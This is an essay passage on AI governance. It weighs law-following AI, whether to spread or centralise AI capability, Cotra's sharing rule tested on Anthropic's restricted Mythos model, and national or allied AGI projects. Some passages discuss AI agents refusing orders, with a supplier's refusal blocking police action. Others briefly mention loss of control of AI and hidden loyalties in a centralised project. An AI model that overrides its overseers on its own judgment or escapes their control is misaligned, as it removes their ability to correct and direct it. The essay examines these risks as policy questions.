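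Law-following AI partly answers this by leaving the developer less to decide. Elected legislators pass statutes and courts settle disputes about them, whereas a developer can change its own values whenever it likes. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, after Google adjusted it to show a wider range of people. Critics took this as evidence that employees' politics were shaping the product. A standard based on law would give such critics less to object to.

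But a purely legal standard would also remove some limits that many people value. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so Claude would have had no general legal reason to refuse to operate one. Anthropic could still have asked for a ban in its contract, and Congress could enact one, but until one of them succeeded, Claude would have to operate the weapons when ordered to.

The developer would also keep some influence, because it trains the model to interpret unclear laws and could favour its own interests. A right of appeal would reduce this influence. If the agent refused an order, an official could ask an independent judge for a quick ruling, which the agent would have to accept. The company could then delay the order but not make the final decision. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that neither Anthropic nor the Trump administration should decide which uses of AI in war are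 lawful.

A company also gains less power by having its AI refuse orders than by issuing them. If a model declines to arrest someone, police officers can still make the arrest. But if the police have handed most of their work to one supplier's AI, there may be no officers left who can do the job, and the supplier's refusal could block the arrest. A government that wants to avoid such a veto should therefore keep enough trained people to run essential services without AI. Those people could also refuse an unlawful order.

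## Is it safer to spread AI capability or to centralise it?

Officials who refuse an unlawful order have little protection if the person who gave it controls the only advanced AI in the country. They would be safer if courts, legislatures, newspapers and rival companies had similarly capable AI. But each additional user might misuse it, for example by attacking a hospital's computers. Keeping AI inside one organisation denies it to most of those people, but gives anyone who wants to seize power a reason to take over that organisation.

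Suppose a capability could cause a disaster, and each person with access has a one in ten million chance of causing one in a given year. The chance of a disaster that year is 0.1% with 10,000 users and 9.5% with a million, and a disaster is almost certain with 100 million. This is a strong reason to limit who can use the capability, but a weak reason to have only one developer. Five developers with 2,000 vetted users each would create about the same risk of misuse as one developer with 10,000, apart from the extra chance that someone steals one of the five models. Having five developers would also prevent any one of them from using the capability unopposed.

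### The case for spreading

Buterin thinks economies of scale now favour the largest organisations, so he wants governments to require more diffusion. His examples include the European rule that phones must share one charging port, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and software licences that require anyone who distributes a modified program to publish its code. He also suggests taxing products according to how much of their technology the maker keeps to itself, with no tax for a maker that shares everything.

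Interoperability lets products from different companies work together, so a customer can leave one company without losing everything else. An AI developer might have to let users move their chat histories, stored preferences and agents to a rival. Buterin also favours "adversarial interoperability", the writer Cory Doctorow's term for connecting to a company's product without the company's permission, as ad blockers do. In AI, the closest equivalent is distillation, which Amodei wants to stop. Distillation lets followers catch up cheaply, so a ban would protect both the leaders' investment and their power.

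Buterin accepts that spreading powerful technology could make the world more dangerous. He proposes d/acc (defensive or decentralised acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without handing control to a central authority. These technologies include air filters and germicidal lamps that stop infections from spreading, tests that find new diseases in sewage, and software that a computer can prove is secure. If attacks usually failed, more people could safely have powerful AI.

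Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that building defences will work, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. Defences can also come too late, since a developer can release a model in a day, while fitting air filters in a country's schools and offices would take years. But unlike access controls, defences work against attackers nobody has identified, including those who use stolen or foreign models.

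Governments could also build publicly owned AI and offer it alongside private models. Universities and courts would then have a system that no company could withdraw. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights, training data and methods. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

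These projects are far from the frontier, and catching up would be expensive. Anthropic's computing costs nearly $10 billion a quarter, or about $40 billion a year. That is twelve times what the American government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. A public model a year behind the frontier would cost much less and could still help a court read evidence or an auditor check accounts. It would need an independent board to keep the government from using it to watch the institutions that rely on it.

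Competition law can divide power without public spending. In 1956 the American government settled a case against the telephone monopoly AT&T by making it license its existing patents, most of them for free. Many young companies built on these patents, which included some on the transistor. A similar order today could make a dominant AI developer share some of its methods or sell computing power to rivals on equal terms. Regulators could also stop cloud companies from buying the developers that rent their chips.

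But competition cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge did not order remedies until September 2025. He told Google to share some search data with rivals and barred exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. American law also allows a company to become a monopoly by making a better product, so a developer that pulled ahead through its own research would not have broken the law by doing so.

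### Would Cotra's rule have worked for Mythos?

Cotra's proposal would work faster than a court. If developers used a model internally, they would have to sell it to anyone, and a third party would check that they did. Anthropic's conduct in April 2026 is a good test of this rule because the rule would have forbidden it.

Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than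 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It did not plan to offer it to the public.

Outside tests partly supported this caution. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found the model a step up from earlier ones, with large gains in simulated multi-step attacks. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

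Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to sell the model to everyone or stop using it, even to find flaws. Selling it would have been dangerous because repairs were slow. By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down to give them more time. Repair had become the harder part of the work, yet Anthropic had offered only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

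Cotra's version of the rule fails this test, but two changes might let it pass. One is to let developers filter dangerous requests. On 9 June, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 sends certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model. This gave the public most of the new model's abilities without the most dangerous ones.

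The other change is to allow a delay. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5, so a 90-day limit would have permitted everything it did. But a fixed delay becomes more dangerous as AI speeds up research, because 90 days of exclusive use could then produce years of progress. A safer version would let a developer use an unreleased model to find and repair flaws, but not to build its next model. The third party would then have to check what employees were using the model for, as well as which models the company had.

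Even this version would leave a developer with several advantages. It could technically obey the rule but set a price that nobody would pay. It could also block requests about AI research by labelling them dangerous, and to prevent this, someone else would have to approve its filters. Although the rule would give everyone access to AI of similar quality, a developer that owned more chips than its customers could run far more copies.

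Restricted access also gave Anthropic power over other organisations. They lobbied the company for two months before it admitted more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026)). Two weeks later it let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5. For a time, anyone who wanted the best tools for defending their software needed approval from the American government, which was fighting Anthropic in court.

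### The case for centralising

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general argument for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Some people would want to use one, so cities could not survive without extraordinary controls.

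Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would cause mass destruction. As a way out, he considers much stronger global governance and preventive policing, which in the extreme could mean that everyone wears a device that monitors them constantly. He does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, and he warns that the same surveillance could support a tyranny.

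Whether AI requires such measures depends on what attackers could do with it. Mythos was alarming, but people can repair software, and the model that finds a flaw can help fix it. An AI that helped an amateur make a contagious virus would be closer to a black ball, because nobody can protect billions of people with a software update. The case for central control is therefore much stronger for some biological knowledge than for AI in general.

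Central control might not be possible either. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, argued that regulation cannot contain AI and that governments should prepare to limit the harm. They thought that both large and small companies could get enough computing power, which is no longer true of frontier training. But the progress of open-weight models supports their conclusion. If those models are six or seven months behind in cyber capability, then by October or November 2026 they should have reached the level Mythos Preview had in April. Access controls gave defenders roughly half a year, which is valuable only if they used it to fix their systems.

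### One national project

In November 2024 an advisory commission on China urged the US Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Proposals for such a programme would usually combine the leading developers' staff and chips in a single project under the president. American companies would stop racing one another, and the government would have fewer sets of model weights to protect.

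Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the benefits of this design less certain than they look. China might respond by speeding up its own work. The project could have better security than a company, but it would attract more serious attempts at theft. Centralisation would remove rival experts who might expose a hidden loyalty, and a project without competitors would have little reason to sell its best AI to the public.

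Forethought describes some safeguards. Private companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The law could forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media, and require it to publish what its AI can do. But these limits would depend on policy, and a sufficiently powerful project might ignore them. Private developers have to sell good products to keep their customers, but a monopoly would do so only as long as someone made it. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power.

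Barnett and Scher reach a similar view of the national project, although they worry most about losing control of AI. They rate the project's risk of misuse as low, but its risks of war, loss of control and a lasting bad regime as high. Under light regulation of private companies, they rate the risks of misuse and loss of control as high, and those of war and a lasting bad regime as medium. They reject both approaches and want countries to work together to build the means to halt dangerous AI development.

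### An alliance with companies

Belfield proposes that the United States share control with allies through a public-private partnership that it would lead. Its members might include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They would share the cost of a giant data centre in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. If a pilot worked, the partnership would build larger machines and absorb the remaining frontier projects. Chipmakers might then sell their best AI chips only to the partnership for a time.

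The partnership would follow the model of the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay part of the cost and receive limited access. The American government would probably make the decisions after informing or consulting its allies, who could object or leave. Belfield expects this to discourage reckless or secret plans, because the American government would have to explain itself to several democracies and to the companies. He ranks the partnership ahead of a private or a national project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second to a national project on security and last on feasibility.

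The right to leave is a strong safeguard at first, because Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential for making the best chips. It would weaken once the project had its chips and its AI could help replace those suppliers. Allies have reason to worry about this because of what happened with the atomic bomb. In 1943 the United States promised Britain that neither country would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. British and Canadian scientists helped build it, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most cooperation.

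Allies could protect themselves better with a veto enforced by technology than with one that depends on a promise. Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after several parties had approved it with digital signatures. He suggests using them to make smuggled chips useless, but in a shared data centre they could also stop one member from training a model alone. The chips would not control what a member did with a finished model, so running it would also have to require keys held by several members.

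Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) goes further and proposes giving the members votes. It argues that if there is a serious risk of the first AGI project gaining enough of an advantage to govern the world in effect, a coalition of democracies should run the project under a temporary charter. Larger members would get more votes, but the allocation would be fixed, because otherwise a country could use AI to create millions of digital citizens and claim votes for them. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty.

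Forethought cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a precedent for a temporary charter. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5%. A permanent agreement later capped any member's vote at 40%. This shows that a dominant country may accept limits on its power, though communications satellites could not have helped the United States defeat the other members.

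### Why racing could defeat its purpose

Supporters of a national project usually say that democracies must reach superintelligence before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind this argument: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. It argues that the same assumptions imply a race would be extremely dangerous.

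If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project's data centres first. Secrecy probably wouldn't prevent an attack, because a project of that size needs visible buildings, chips and electricity. Chinese spies could end the American lead by stealing the model, but preventing theft would give China more reason to use force. A race would also leave less time to learn how to control a system that is assumed to be capable of defeating the strongest armies.

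The United States could win the race and still lose the democracy it was trying to protect. An AI that could overpower China's army would also give the few Americans who controlled it a decisive advantage over all other Americans. Racing would increase this danger because the government would develop the system quickly and in secret, leaving voters and legislators little chance to set limits.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it believed the other would. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability q should do the same if

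10q > 2q + (1 − q)

which is true when q is above one in nine. A small amount of trust is therefore enough. But this result depends heavily on how much a country values winning alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, each would need to be more than 50% confident in the other. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always look better and the dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who thinks superintelligence would be easy to control might well value it that highly.

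Katzke and Futerman hope that inspectors could build trust, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from ordinary commercial AI. That difference now seems doubtful, since developers train general models for paying customers on the same kinds of chips. Katzke and Futerman's argument is also less relevant if AI improves gradually, because then no country would gain a decisive advantage by being first. Most of the argument would not apply to a public project that built useful models without trying to get ahead of China.

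Spreading AI can cause a race too. Cotra points out that a closer contest leaves developers less time to make their AI safe. A company six months ahead can spend three months on extra tests and still lead, while a company two weeks ahead cannot. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which deliberately presents only the case against a single project, concedes that safety standards may be harder to coordinate when more groups develop AI. Forethought notes that rivals may also improve safety by examining each other's models and competing to look responsible. But that helps only if customers can tell which models are safe. A waiting period that applied to every developer would be more reliable, because no company would lose its place by being careful.

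### Designs in between

Open-weight release limits the power of developers more than any other way of spreading AI capability, but nobody can undo it. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. People who have a model's weights can also train away its safeguards. If a government discovers a dangerous ability in a model after an open release, it can warn people and improve defences, but it cannot recall the copies.

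Staged access avoids this by letting people use a model on the developer's servers before anyone receives the weights, if anyone ever does. Careful defenders get access first, then a wider group, then the public. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access for security work since October 2026. To limit favouritism, an independent body could publish the criteria, hear appeals from rejected organisations, and set an end date for each restriction that applies unless there is new evidence of danger. Organisations in poorer countries should be able to apply too, since attackers can exploit the same software there.

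Another compromise is to let anyone pay to use a model while a few developers keep the weights, watch for misuse and close abusive accounts. The leading closed models work roughly this way today, and it leaves users dependent on the developers. A law could require developers to give a reason and allow a quick appeal before closing the account of a newspaper, court or opposition party.

Governments could also, as Belfield suggests, license several developers and require one regulator's approval for each release. The companies would still compete, and a customer refused by one could try another. But the regulator's failures could affect them all. Companies might capture the regulator and get a dangerous model approved, or the regulator might block every developer that displeased the president. Courts would need to review refusals, and an outside group would need enough information to challenge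 approvals.

The table compares the designs by where each is most exposed.

| Design | Who could seize control | Who could misuse the capability | What happens if an overseer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight release** | Hardly anyone, for the released model | Anyone with enough chips | Nobody can recall the model |
| **Required diffusion and interoperability** | A leader that improves faster than it has to share | More companies and their customers | New work becomes secret, but earlier knowledge stays public |
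| **Defensive technology (d/acc)** | Whoever could before | The same people, with less effect | Installed defences keep working |
| **Public AI** | The government that funds it | That government and the users | People can still turn to private models |
| **Competition policy** | Developers that collude | Customers of any developer | The largest company absorbs its rivals |
| **Sale of internal models** | The developer with the most chips | Customers who get past the filters | A developer hides its best model |
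| **Single national project** | The president or the project's leaders | The same people, or thieves | No other American developer can take over |
| **US-led partnership** | The American government | Members with access, or thieves | Allies can leave, while the project still needs them |
| **Coalition with weighted votes** | A bloc with enough votes | Member governments | Other members can outvote the offender |
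| **Staged access** | Whoever chooses the recipients | Approved users | Favourites get access, though a later overseer can withdraw it |
| **Wide use, restricted control** | The few developers with the weights | Customers who get past the filters | Abuse continues, or developers cut off critics |
| **Several licensed developers** | A regulator and developers acting together | Customers of any licensed developer | One bad decision can affect every developer |

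Several of these designs work better together. Defensive technology helps under any of them, and public AI would give citizens an alternative if licensed developers cut them off. Governments could license several developers, stage access to the most dangerous capabilities and allow wide use of everything else. This would keep some rivals in place without giving everyone the means to cause a disaster. It probably wouldn't be enough if one developer's lead suddenly grew to the equivalent of years of progress, or if amateurs could use a slightly older open model to start an epidemic.

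A government that is unsure which danger is greater should be slow to make choices it cannot reverse. Openly releasing a dangerous model is one such choice, and centralising development in a single project may be another. Congress could later merge several licensed developers if they proved too hard to control, but it would find it much harder to split up a single project that already ran the army's AI.
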